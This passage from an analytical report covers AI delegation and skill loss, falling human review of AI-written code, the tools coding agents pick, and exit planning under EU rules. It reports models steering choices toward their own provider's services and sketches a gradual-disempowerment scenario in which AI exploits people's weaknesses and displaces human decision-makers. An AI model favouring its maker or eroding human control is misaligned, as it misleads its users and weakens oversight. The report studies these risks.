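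The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

People working without AI encountered a median of three errors, compared with one for those using it. Shen and Tamkin believe that fixing these errors taught people how the library worked. This is plausible, since many of the errors involved the ideas the quiz tested.

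The average also conceals large differences between ways of using AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
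| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who had AI write everything saved only a few minutes and learned much less than those who asked about concepts. The groups were tiny, though, and because people chose their own approach, those curious enough to ask for an explanation might have learned more with any tool.

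The trial lasted about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and had no need to use Trio again. It therefore measured whether people learned something new, and cannot show whether a programmer with ten years' experience would lose existing skills. Participants had to type questions to the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Today's coding agents do far more without being asked, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to affect learning more. Both did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so they had no obvious commercial reason to find this result.

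In an earlier pilot, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings in the next pilot, and about a quarter still used it. A company that asks its staff to practise without AI may have the same problem.

### A model of skill and delegation

These studies measured skill over periods from an hour to a few years. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use mathematics to ask where a person might end up after that. They imagine someone who does many similar tasks, some alone and some by delegating them to AI. The person's skill is θ, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The share of tasks the person delegates is *p*. Both change over time:

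dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)²]

The left-hand sides are the rates at which skill and delegation change. In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from practice, which is larger when the person does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is forgetting, which grows with delegation, and Δ sets its strength.

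The second equation compares the person's expected error, (1 − θ)², with the AI's, (1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)², where θ<sub>a</sub> is the AI's skill. Whenever the AI's expected error is smaller, the person delegates more, at a speed set by κ. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1. The person considers only how well current tasks turn out, not how delegation will affect future skill.

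If someone else fixes delegation at a constant level p<sub>0</sub>, only the skill equation is left:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ) − Δp<sub>0</sub>θ]

Skill then settles where learning and forgetting cancel out:

stable skill = (1 − p<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>0</sub> + Δp<sub>0</sub>)

With forgetting at Δ = 2 and 30 per cent of tasks delegated, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. The result is the same whether the person started as a novice or an expert.

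When delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes. The person ends either with perfect skill and no delegation, or with no skill and complete delegation. Between them is a saddle point, where neither quantity changes but a slight push in the wrong direction sends both away for good. A ball balanced on a mountain pass is in a similar position. The saddle is where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegation equals:

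p = (1 − θ<sub>a</sub>) / (1 − θ<sub>a</sub> + Δθ<sub>a</sub>)

Huang and Vishnoi set the AI's skill at 0.5, Δ at 2 and κ at 3 in their default case. The saddle is then at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. A line through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. For a person with a skill of 0.4, the line is at a delegation level of about 0.24, by their approximation.

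Suppose this person begins by delegating 30 per cent of tasks. Learning is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and forgetting is 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, so their skill rises at first. But their expected error is 0.36 and the AI's is 0.25, so they also start to delegate more. Their skill peaks at about 0.43, when they are delegating around 40 per cent of tasks. After that they practise too little to offset the forgetting, and their skill falls towards zero.

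If the same person starts by delegating 20 per cent of the work, their skill rises faster and overtakes the AI's while they are still delegating about a quarter of it. From then on, they get better results alone and gradually stop delegating.

| Delegation, for a person who starts at skill 0.4 | Final skill |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Starts at 0.2 and follows results | 1 |
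| Starts at 0.3 and follows results | 0 |

The collapse happens because each loss of skill makes the AI look better by comparison, so the person delegates more and practices less. Forgetting alone does not explain it, since the second and fourth rows start from the same position, and the person ends up slightly better than the AI when delegation is fixed at 0.3.

Regaining the skill resembles leaving a competency trap. In the model, a person at skill 0.4 who works without AI needs about 0.74 units of time to match an AI of skill 0.5. A person who has dropped to 0.1 needs about 3.1 units and does worse work than the AI throughout that period. That person can still regain the skill, but will never start if they always choose whichever option currently gives better results.

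Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, and they chose its equations partly for ease of analysis. The two outcomes remained in most of the variations they tried. In one variation, people learn something from reading the AI's work, which may be roughly what the programmers who asked for explanations were doing. The bad outcome is then milder. With a learning strength of 1, skill would settle at about 0.17 in the default case instead of zero.

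The medical studies do not test the feedback between results and delegation. In Poland, the date determined whether the AI was on, and it was on for just over half of the examinations in the later period. The Norwegian researchers also decided when each doctor had the software. Both arrangements are closer to fixed delegation, for which the model has a single stable outcome. The closest example of the feedback is the group of programmers who began by asking questions and then handed over all the coding, but that group had only four people.

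### Why better AI widens the danger zone

In the model, delegation keeps rising until the person is better than the AI. If the AI's skill is 0.5, someone who starts at 0.4 needs to gain only 0.1 to match it. If the AI's skill is 0.8, delegation rises the whole way from 0.4 to 0.8, so the person practices less and less while still needing a lot of practice to catch up.

The saddle therefore moves to skill 0.8 and a delegation level of one ninth. At skill 0.4, the dividing line drops from a delegation level of about 0.24 to about 0.02, so a person who begins by delegating one task in twenty eventually loses the skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the set of starting points leading to skill loss never shrinks as the AI becomes more skilled. They also prove that every starting point, however cautious, lies on the dividing line at some level of AI skill below perfection.

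With a better AI, the skill loss also stays hidden for longer. A person practising alone from 0.4 reaches skill 0.5 after 0.74 units of time but takes about 10.9 units to reach 0.9. Until then, a colleague who delegates may well be producing better work, and a manager comparing the two would see no reason for concern.

AI has improved quickly, and an improvement can change a person's risk of losing skill before they do anything differently. A person with a skill of 0.6 has no reason to delegate to an AI at 0.5. When a new version arrives at 0.8, the same person starts delegating again and may now delegate enough to lose skill. People who overestimate the AI face a similar risk, because how much they delegate depends on how good they believe it is.

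### When a whole group stops checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies Brian Arthur's idea of lock-in to groups of people who must decide whether to delegate to AI and whether to verify its output. Hila extends the idea from technologies to social habits, where several causes of lock-in operate together. Individuals settle into whatever way of using AI seems good enough to them. Hila considers how these habits combine when people act without communicating, when they take cues from those around them, and when an institution sets rules.

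Hila argues that without communication or rules, the group ends up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. As an invented example, suppose two claims handlers rely on the same case files. Checking the AI's entries takes a handler 3 units of effort and is worth 2 units to each of them, because both use the corrected files. If both check, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one checks, that handler loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks and both gain nothing.

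This would explain why a group might let its standards slip, but it is not path dependence, because the two handlers reach the same result from any starting point. History matters more in an idea that Hila takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, that people often join in once enough others have. In a team of ten handlers, suppose one will stop checking regardless, the second will stop once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have stopped. If the second handler waits for two colleagues instead, only the first ever stops, though a manager who looked at either team beforehand would probably see no difference.

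Hila regards these group habits as less permanent than the endpoints in Huang and Vishnoi's model, since users who keep noticing errors may change how they work. But a group that has stopped checking will notice fewer errors, and members who have also lost skill may miss errors even when they check. Hila's argument is theoretical. It is more worrying for a profession or a society than for a single firm, because a firm's manager can require checks and inspect a sample of them.

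### What an organisation can do that one learner cannot

Huang and Vishnoi model a person who has no employer. An organisation can set delegation by rule instead of letting it follow results, much as aviation authorities encourage airlines to have pilots fly by hand. In the model's default case, fixing delegation at 0.3 is enough to keep a useful level of skill.

Huang and Vishnoi try making delegation less attractive by adding a cost to each delegated task. For a person who started at skill 0.4 and delegated 30 per cent of tasks, a cost of 0.11 would make the AI look no better than the person's own work, and the person would go on to reach full skill. Huang and Vishnoi also propose that people cut back faster once they see the AI doing worse than they do, but this would help only those already better than the AI, not beginners.

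An organisation can also choose who gets the practice. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has 20 claims handlers and wants people to decide 10 per cent of its claims. If every handler delegates 90 per cent of their work, the formula for fixed delegation gives each of them a stable skill of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.8), or about 0.05. If two handlers instead do all of their claims by hand and the other 18 delegate everything, those two approach full skill. People decide the same number of claims in both cases, but only the second arrangement leaves the insurer with anyone who can do the job well.

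That calculation is a rough use of the model because it measures practice as a share of a person's work, when a few difficult claims a month might be enough to keep an experienced handler skilled. Relying on two specialists is also risky, since both could resign in the same year. But the calculation suggests that giving everybody a small amount of practice could satisfy a rule without preserving much skill.

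A company can also replace lost skills by hiring, as long as other companies still train people. An insurer that automates can recruit from competitors that haven't. If all insurers automate, the pool of skilled workers shrinks as people retire, and the beginners who should replace them may have learned as little as the heaviest AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study. The IRS already has this problem with programmers who know its oldest code, though AI did not cause it.

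Organisations also have a weakness that the model's single person lacks, because managers see finished work, which may be improving while their employees' skill declines. Checking the tasks that people still do alone is not enough, because they may keep the ones they find easy. Huang and Vishnoi recommend occasional, randomly chosen tasks that people must do without AI. The insurer could give each handler a few randomly selected claims a month to decide without AI, and compare their decisions with an experienced reviewer's. This would take some time, but the insurer would learn about a loss of skill before it had to depend on that skill.

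None of the studies above followed a whole organisation, so they don't measure how well hiring, training and reserves offset skill loss in individuals. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried AI for three months, found no improvement in detection and went back to working without it. But three months is short, and the doctors had never stopped doing the examinations themselves.

### When lost skill matters

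If AI stays better than people and remains available, losing a skill may do very little harm. Even in the model's bad outcome, the person's work ends up as good as the AI's. In the default case, the expected error falls from 0.36 at the start to 0.25. The outcome counts as a loss only because the same person, practising alone, would eventually have become perfect.

That assumption is doubtful for many tasks. If a person's skill could never exceed 0.7 and the AI's is 0.9, delegation gives better results now and later. As AI overtakes more experts, Huang and Vishnoi's warning about long-run performance applies to fewer tasks, even though skill loss becomes more likely.

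The colonoscopy figures give a rough idea of how much availability matters. Zhou cites a summary of 44 randomised trials in which detection rates were 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose that doctors who get used to AI really do lose 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. A clinic that uses AI for a share *f* of its examinations then changes its average detection rate by:

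8f − 6(1 − f)

The clinic breaks even when it uses AI for about 43 per cent of examinations. At 95 per cent it gains 7.3 points, so an occasional day without AI hardly affects the average. A clinic that uses it for one examination in five would do worse than one that never bought it.

The figures come from different countries and may overstate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors working without AI in some trials may have performed worse because they had become used to it. In the most extreme case, this would account for 6 of the 8 points, leaving a true gain of only 2. The clinic would then need to use AI for 75 per cent of examinations to break even.

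Average results matter less when a failure could be catastrophic, or when AI is likely to be unavailable when people need it most. A military that loses its planning software during an attack can't make up for it with good results in peacetime. For most companies, a complete loss of AI is less likely than the loss of one supplier. When Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models for 19 days, customers could still use older ones.

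Uneven ability is probably a more common problem. An AI might handle 90 per cent of claims perfectly and get the other 10 per cent completely wrong. Its average error would be 0.1, which corresponds to a skill of about 0.68 in the model. A handler with a skill of 0.6 has an average error of 0.16 and so keeps delegating claims, including those the AI always gets wrong. Real handlers might learn which claims to keep, but only if they can recognise a wrong decision.

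A company may not need staff who can do a task themselves if the work can be checked in other ways. For example, a logic solver can compare old and new versions of a program, as in the research on translating COBOL, and a second AI model may catch some of the first one's mistakes. Skill is harder to replace when nobody has written down what a good result looks like, which could easily happen if the insurer went back to selling the complicated policies it had dropped.

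## AI agents that make operating decisions faster than people review them

An AI agent can produce work faster than experienced people can check it. The best evidence so far comes from software companies, because their coding agents already make many small operating commitments, such as choosing a database or deciding how to store a customer's address, and the companies keep a record of every change.

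### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

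The share of these changes that developers had to undo fell slightly. But the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
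| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI reviewers may catch as many faults as the people they replaced, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That is reassuring about mistakes, but it is little evidence about lock-in. Developers revert a change when it causes trouble, whereas an operating commitment usually works well, and none of the drugstore chain's leases would have counted as an error.

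The company could still return to its old level of human review, but reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests as they do now to bring the share with written comments back to 39 per cent. Its managers evidently knew that reviewers were overloaded, because they began to let AI approve some changes, but the measure they had chosen for the project covered only the gain in speed.

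There are also signs of a learning effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. He and colleagues caution that AI may not be the cause, since productive developers may simply use it more. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections begun since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A manager who followed these figures would put more work into the newer systems and leave the old ones alone, which might make the old ones harder to replace later.

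### Who understands the code

Reviewing a colleague's code teaches people how it works, so a team that reviews less may know less about its own systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses review rates as a rough measure of human attention in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

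This gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors more equally, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of the gap. The rate fell below 30 per cent for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many agents at once. But the same group's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

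Attention is also only a proxy for understanding, and the evidence on how AI affects understanding is mixed. He and colleagues cite research by Martin-Lopez and others, which found that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding, and a controlled experiment by Borg and others, in which developers who took over code written with AI had no more trouble than usual changing it. Developers can also now ask a model to explain unfamiliar code, although the reasons behind the code may be as hard to recover as they are at the IRS.

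### The tools that agents choose

When a programmer asks an agent to "add a database", the agent often picks a product and installs it. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, analysed 2,430 responses from Anthropic's coding agent to requests that named no product. When the agent chose a tool for automatically testing and releasing code, it picked GitHub Actions 94 per cent of the time. When it chose one for payments, it picked Stripe 91 per cent of the time. Ong and Vikati cannot tell whether the agent favours these products because they are good or because they appear often in its training data. Either way, thousands of companies could end up with the same suppliers without any of them comparing the alternatives.

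Newer models more often write the feature themselves. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test with Claude Fable 5, which wrote its own code in 21.4 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one case, Fable 5 wrote a small cache, which keeps recent results in memory so that a program does not have to fetch them again. It included a note that the company could later replace the cache with Redis, a widely used product. About a third of the features it wrote itself came with a similar note.

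An agent that writes such notes and keeps each feature separate makes it easier to change course later. It also reduces supplier lock-in, but leaves the company with more of its own code to maintain. Amplifying sells research to the makers of programming tools, so it benefits if they worry about what agents choose.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, looked for a different problem, which is that a model might favour products sold by its own developer or that developer's partners. They calculated:

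bias = how often the model picks its own provider's services − how often unaffiliated models pick them

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 18.8 percentage points when it wrote single pieces of code and 39.2 points when it worked as an agent on a ten-file project. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias.

The ten-file projects also tested whether an early choice persists. The first file might need a messaging service, while four later files needed unrelated services, such as translation, that any of the main providers could supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in about three-quarters of its runs, and in those runs it chose Google for 90.3 per cent of the later files.

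That figure overstates the effect of the first choice, because a model that tends to choose Google would probably have picked it for many of the later files anyway. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus may be better evidence, because it rarely began with Alibaba's services, but when it did, they made up 77.8 per cent of the later choices. But this happened in only about nine of 200 runs, and those may have come from a few similar tasks. Using one provider throughout is also often sensible, since it means one bill and one set of passwords. Catal and colleagues did not compare the agents with human programmers, so it is unclear whether agents stay with their first provider more than people do.

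A feedback loop could also develop across the industry. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that AI succeeded far more often with a few dominant frameworks, the ready-made structures for building applications, than with less common ones. If programmers choose the dominant frameworks for this reason, they will publish more code that uses them, and future models will be trained on more of it. But the advantage may be small in most cases. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) compared libraries that do similar jobs and found that the quality of AI's code differed significantly in only about 11 per cent of pairs.

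Agents do not always choose the most popular tool. In one type of project in Amplifying's test, Fable 5 chose the newer database tool Drizzle 13 times and the established Prisma once.

### Why a quarterly review could come too late

Even if every decision is reasonable, their number can become a problem. Suppose an agent makes 400 operating decisions a day, and 1 per cent of them would each take staff 3 hours to undo. The cost of leaving the current system then grows by 400 × 0.01 × 3 = 12 hours a day. Suppose also that an alternative system would save the company 800 hours of work, before subtracting the cost of switching. The time until switching stops being worthwhile is:

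days = value of the alternative / (decisions per day × share that are hard to undo × hours to undo each)

This gives 800 / 12 = 66.7, so by day 67 the company would lose by switching. A board that reviews the operation every quarter would first look at it around day 90, when switching would take 1,080 hours. If people made 20 such decisions a day instead, the time needed to switch would grow by only 0.6 hours a day. It would reach 800 hours after 1,333 days, more than three and a half years, and the board would have held 14 quarterly reviews by then.

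Spot checks might not help much. A manager who checked a random ten of one day's 400 decisions would miss all four of the costly ones about nine times in ten. Even a manager who found one would see a problem that takes three hours to fix, which hardly seems worth raising with the board.

The number of decisions is realistic. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 230 pull requests a day over the whole period, and each could contain several decisions. The other numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what share of an agent's decisions are hard to undo.

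The agent and the people in this example both reach the limit after about 26,700 decisions. The agent is more dangerous only because the board reviews the operation at fixed time intervals. A board could instead order a review after every 10,000 decisions. The agent's operation would then be reviewed every 25 days, and the time needed to switch would grow by 300 hours between reviews.

### What would change the result

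The example assumes that when a decision adds time, it always adds 3 hours, and that the value of the alternative stays the same. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Change to the example | Day by which switching stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| With an agent's help, staff can undo each costly decision in 15 minutes | 800 |
| Ordinary replacement of old work removes 2% of the accumulated cost each day | Never |
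| The alternative is worth 20 times as much, because the operation is 20 times larger | 1,334 |
| For every pair of costly decisions, undoing them takes an extra minute | 45 |

The most important possibility is that an agent able to make 400 decisions a day could reverse them just as fast, much as AI already helps to translate old code. People would still have to decide what they want instead and test the result, so reversing the decisions would probably still take some time.

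In the third row, the cost levels off at 12 / 0.02 = 600 hours, which is less than the alternative is worth. This could happen in a company that rewrites its software often. The fourth row applies if the better system saves a little time on each piece of work, so a busier operation gains more from it. The agent's speed then doesn't affect how long the board has.

The last row supports the opposite conclusion. If decisions depend on each other, the company cannot undo one without adjusting the rest, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of decisions, from 45 pairs among ten decisions to 4,950 among a hundred.

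The basic example is also not path dependence in the strict sense, because the switching cost rises by the same amount each day and nothing makes the next use of the agent more attractive. A learning effect like the one at the software company would make it more attractive.

Agents' mistakes may be harder to detect and reverse in other fields than in software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software as an exception because programs can check an agent's output and errors appear quickly. Developers can also restore an earlier version of their code, but an insurer that did so would not undo the letters and payments its customers had already received. It might also take years to learn that it had priced a policy badly. But agents are less reliable in such fields because their work is harder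 to check, so companies may delegate less to them.

### Whether a model will abandon a failing plan

A company short of reviewers might ask the agent whether its earlier decisions still make sense. This would not help if the agent tended to stand by its past choices, as people often do when they escalate their commitment to a failing project.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a classic experiment designed for people. The model played an executive who had invested in one of two divisions and now had another $20 million to divide between them. When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave it only $4.65 million on average. When an earlier executive had made the first choice, the model gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. People typically do the opposite and give the most money to a failing division they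 chose themselves.

The results looked very different in two other set-ups. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one copy was in charge and the other advised. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper's averages contradict each other. It reports that one division received an average of 46.2 per cent of the money in one group and 99.2 per cent in the other, which would make the overall average about 73 per cent, but the paper gives it as 48.7 per cent.

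In the last set-up, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, it gave that division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues did not test the same decision without these details, so they cannot tell which ones mattered. A person with those stock options might also favour the division out of self-interest.

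Later work supports the first result more than the others. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B under any condition tested, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects, which a working agent would have to discover for itself.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to that situation. They gave models questions about invented people and organisations, and a small collection of documents to search. One question asked which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. Before the model began, Xiao and Yu filled its record with ten fruitless searches about the event's organising committee. They checked whether the model switched to a more useful line of search. For comparison,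 other runs began with ten neutral searches of the same length.

The dead-end record made switching less common in eight of the nine models tested. In seven of those, the drop was 4 to 17 percentage points, and most of the seven still switched in most runs. The eighth, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 per cent of runs after the neutral searches but in 23.5 per cent after the dead end. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

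The record of past searches seems to have steered what the model looked for next, which is closer to path dependence than to escalation. Escalation should have made the model stick more firmly to its own work, and it did not. If the record did steer the model, a company could have a second agent review decisions without seeing the first agent's history. However, the tasks allowed only 12 searches and document readings, and nobody has shown that the effect builds up over months of work.

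### Options that a model will not recommend

Even an agent with no history has tendencies from its training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the range of recommendations a company can get from a model, given how the model's developer trained it. A company usually cannot change that training, though it can change the prompt.

Suppose a model has two options and recommends the more cautious one with probability *p* when the prompt favours neither. To make it recommend the other option at least half the time, the company has to shift its behaviour by at least:

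−½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

The result is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.51 when *p* is 0.9, and about 1.61 when *p* is 0.99. If the training allows less movement than this amount, no prompt will reverse the recommendation.

Park tested the idea with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while monitoring the contamination or stop production to find the source. Park first posed each dilemma neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a looming bankruptcy. Each pairing of a dilemma with one kind of pressure counts as one case in the last column.

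| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the cautious option | Cases in which pressure reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two versions of Llama give the clearest evidence because they differ mainly in their later training. That training also changed whose interests the model ranked first. When Park asked each version to rank five groups affected by a decision, the earlier version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers and the later version in 28 per cent.

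Park concludes that better prompts cannot solve the problem, but three kinds of pressure, each stated briefly, are not enough to establish this. A company with a good reason for the less cautious option would explain it in detail. It is also doubtful that the models should have changed their answers. A human adviser who was told that the company was short of money and still wanted to find the source of the contamination would be doing the job well.

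The finding matters more if managers stop considering options that the model does not recommend. Nobody would have rejected those options, so the company would have no record of losing them. Something similar may have happened at Intel in the 1990s, when even its new ventures were mostly further uses for the PC. Park's experiment does not measure this directly, because the prompts named both options. A better test would be to ask models an open question and note which reasonable plans never come up.

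### From one company to a whole society

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their economies and governments gradually, without any AI system ever seizing power. They called this gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the argument in order to criticise it. It assumes that AI becomes more capable than human experts in many connected fields, and that this affects three parts of society:

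- In the economy, AI replaces workers and then also the people who make economic decisions.
- In culture, AI-generated material increasingly shapes what people see and believe, and may exploit their weaknesses.
- In politics, AI comes to run a state that works efficiently but gives citizens no real part in governing.

Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people find that they cannot in practice reverse the process.

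Dependence might spread from one firm to the next. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples wants to return to human claims handlers, who take two days to settle a claim. If its competitors' AI systems settle claims in a minute, many customers will leave. If banks and repair shops also use agents that expect an immediate answer, the insurer will have trouble dealing with them. This is a coordination effect, in which each organisation that speeds up makes it harder for the others to stay slow.

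People's political power could weaken in a similar way. Governments and employers listen to people partly because they depend on their work and taxes. If AI supplied most of the work, people would have less power to demand that decisions be returned to them. Losing influence in one area would then make it harder to resist losing it in another.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and leave out organised resistance. According to Jedlička, the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe between different parts of society only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows a trend. People react to what they expect a technology to do, and may form movements, demand laws or refuse to use it long before the predicted result arrives. Jedlička therefore expects a future with more branches and reversals than a steady slide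 would have.

The union's success in saving 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank is a small example of this corrective feedback, but it depended partly on staff who were still there and could describe what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance weakens as organisations need people less. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will object while they still have the power to change decisions.

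Jedlička's critique is more convincing as an argument against a smooth decline than as a reason for comfort. Jedlička lists path dependence and lock-in among the social processes that will shape the future of AI, and warns that expecting very advanced AI could itself set off major conflict.

A society can also depend on something completely and still control it. No modern city could manage without electricity, yet governments regulate power companies and change the rules when they want to. Similarly, a society might be unable to return to human claims handlers, which is method lock-in, but still be able to tell its AI systems to handle claims differently. Gradual disempowerment requires course lock-in as well. This is more likely with AI than with electricity because AI can recommend what to do next. Park's results suggest that changing a model's instructions may not always change its advice,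 but those results concern small models and dilemmas in which the advice was often good.

The Pentagon and many companies changed AI models within months. This is evidence against rapid lock-in at a single organisation, but not against the claim that a whole society could lose the ability to reverse course over decades. That claim sets no deadline, so no successful reversal today could refute it. There would be much stronger evidence for it if a government ordered a change in how AI ran its benefits system and then found that nobody could carry it out.

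## Rules that require organisations to keep a way out

An organisation can change course more easily if it has prepared to. But preparation costs money every year and helps only if something goes wrong, so managers have reason to put it off. Two European laws and two pieces of US government guidance call for preparation anyway. Three cover suppliers, and the fourth covers pilots' ability to fly by hand.

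### Financial firms must test their exits

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its exit rule covers technology services that support a firm's "critical or important functions", such as payments or insurance claims. Under Article 28(8), which Springlex (2022) reproduces, a firm must be able to leave such a supplier without disrupting its business, breaching regulations or giving clients a worse service. It must identify alternatives and have a written exit plan that is "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. According to Unified Compliance, the contract must also require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

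National regulators supervise the firms, and European authorities oversee the suppliers they list as critical. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

In Germany, DORA's rules on managing technology risk will also apply to leasing and factoring firms from January 1, 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *BaFin beerdigt die BAIT* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes separate EBA guidelines, published in September, for non-technology services.

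Suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Supplier failure is therefore common enough to plan for, but this figure doesn't show that exit plans work, because firms normally wait for a supplier to fix an outage rather than leave. Better evidence would compare how long firms took to leave critical suppliers with how long they had planned to take, but no regulator seems to have published this.

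### An exit plan on the day

Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) shows what a plan can contain. A firm fills in one part for the whole organisation and another for each contract that supports a critical function, and it logs every test. The template also includes a runbook, which lists the steps for the day the firm leaves a supplier: declare, notify, freeze, execute, verify and close. The table applies these steps, with invented details, to the insurer from earlier examples and its AI supplier.

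| Step | What the plan says | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The head of operations decides to leave | The head of operations waits, hoping the supplier will recover |
| Notify | Staff tell the regulator and the second supplier | Many other customers call the second supplier that day |
| Freeze | Engineers stop changes and export the data | The old system is already offline, so the newest claims are missing |
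| Execute | The second supplier and 20 claims handlers take over | Some of the handlers have left |
| Verify | Reviewers check a sample of decisions | They look for the old model's mistakes and miss new ones |
| Close | The old supplier deletes the insurer's data | A forgotten program still sends claims to the old system |

Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. In last year's test, the second supplier's system decided 600 a day and the 20 handlers decided 20 each, which was just enough. By the time the first supplier fails, only ten handlers remain, and the second supplier can take only 400 claims a day because other customers have arrived too. The insurer now decides 400 + 200 = 600 claims a day, so its backlog grows by 400 a day. If the insurer can tolerate a backlog of 2,000, it passes that limit on the sixth day.

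The insurer ran the test honestly, but the conditions it measured had since changed. The insurer could have reserved capacity with the second supplier, or repeated the test when handlers left. Frequent changes also make a plan go out of date. In the earlier example, the AI agent's decisions added 12 hours of switching work a day, so a plan tested once a year could understate that work by 4,380 hours by the next test.

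Contract terms don't solve these problems. Copla warns that a firm may have the legal right to end a service and still be "operationally stuck". A transition period is also useless if the supplier is bankrupt or a government has ordered it to stop providing the service. For example, when Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models in June 2026, no promise to customers could have kept those models available.

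### Leaving a cloud provider

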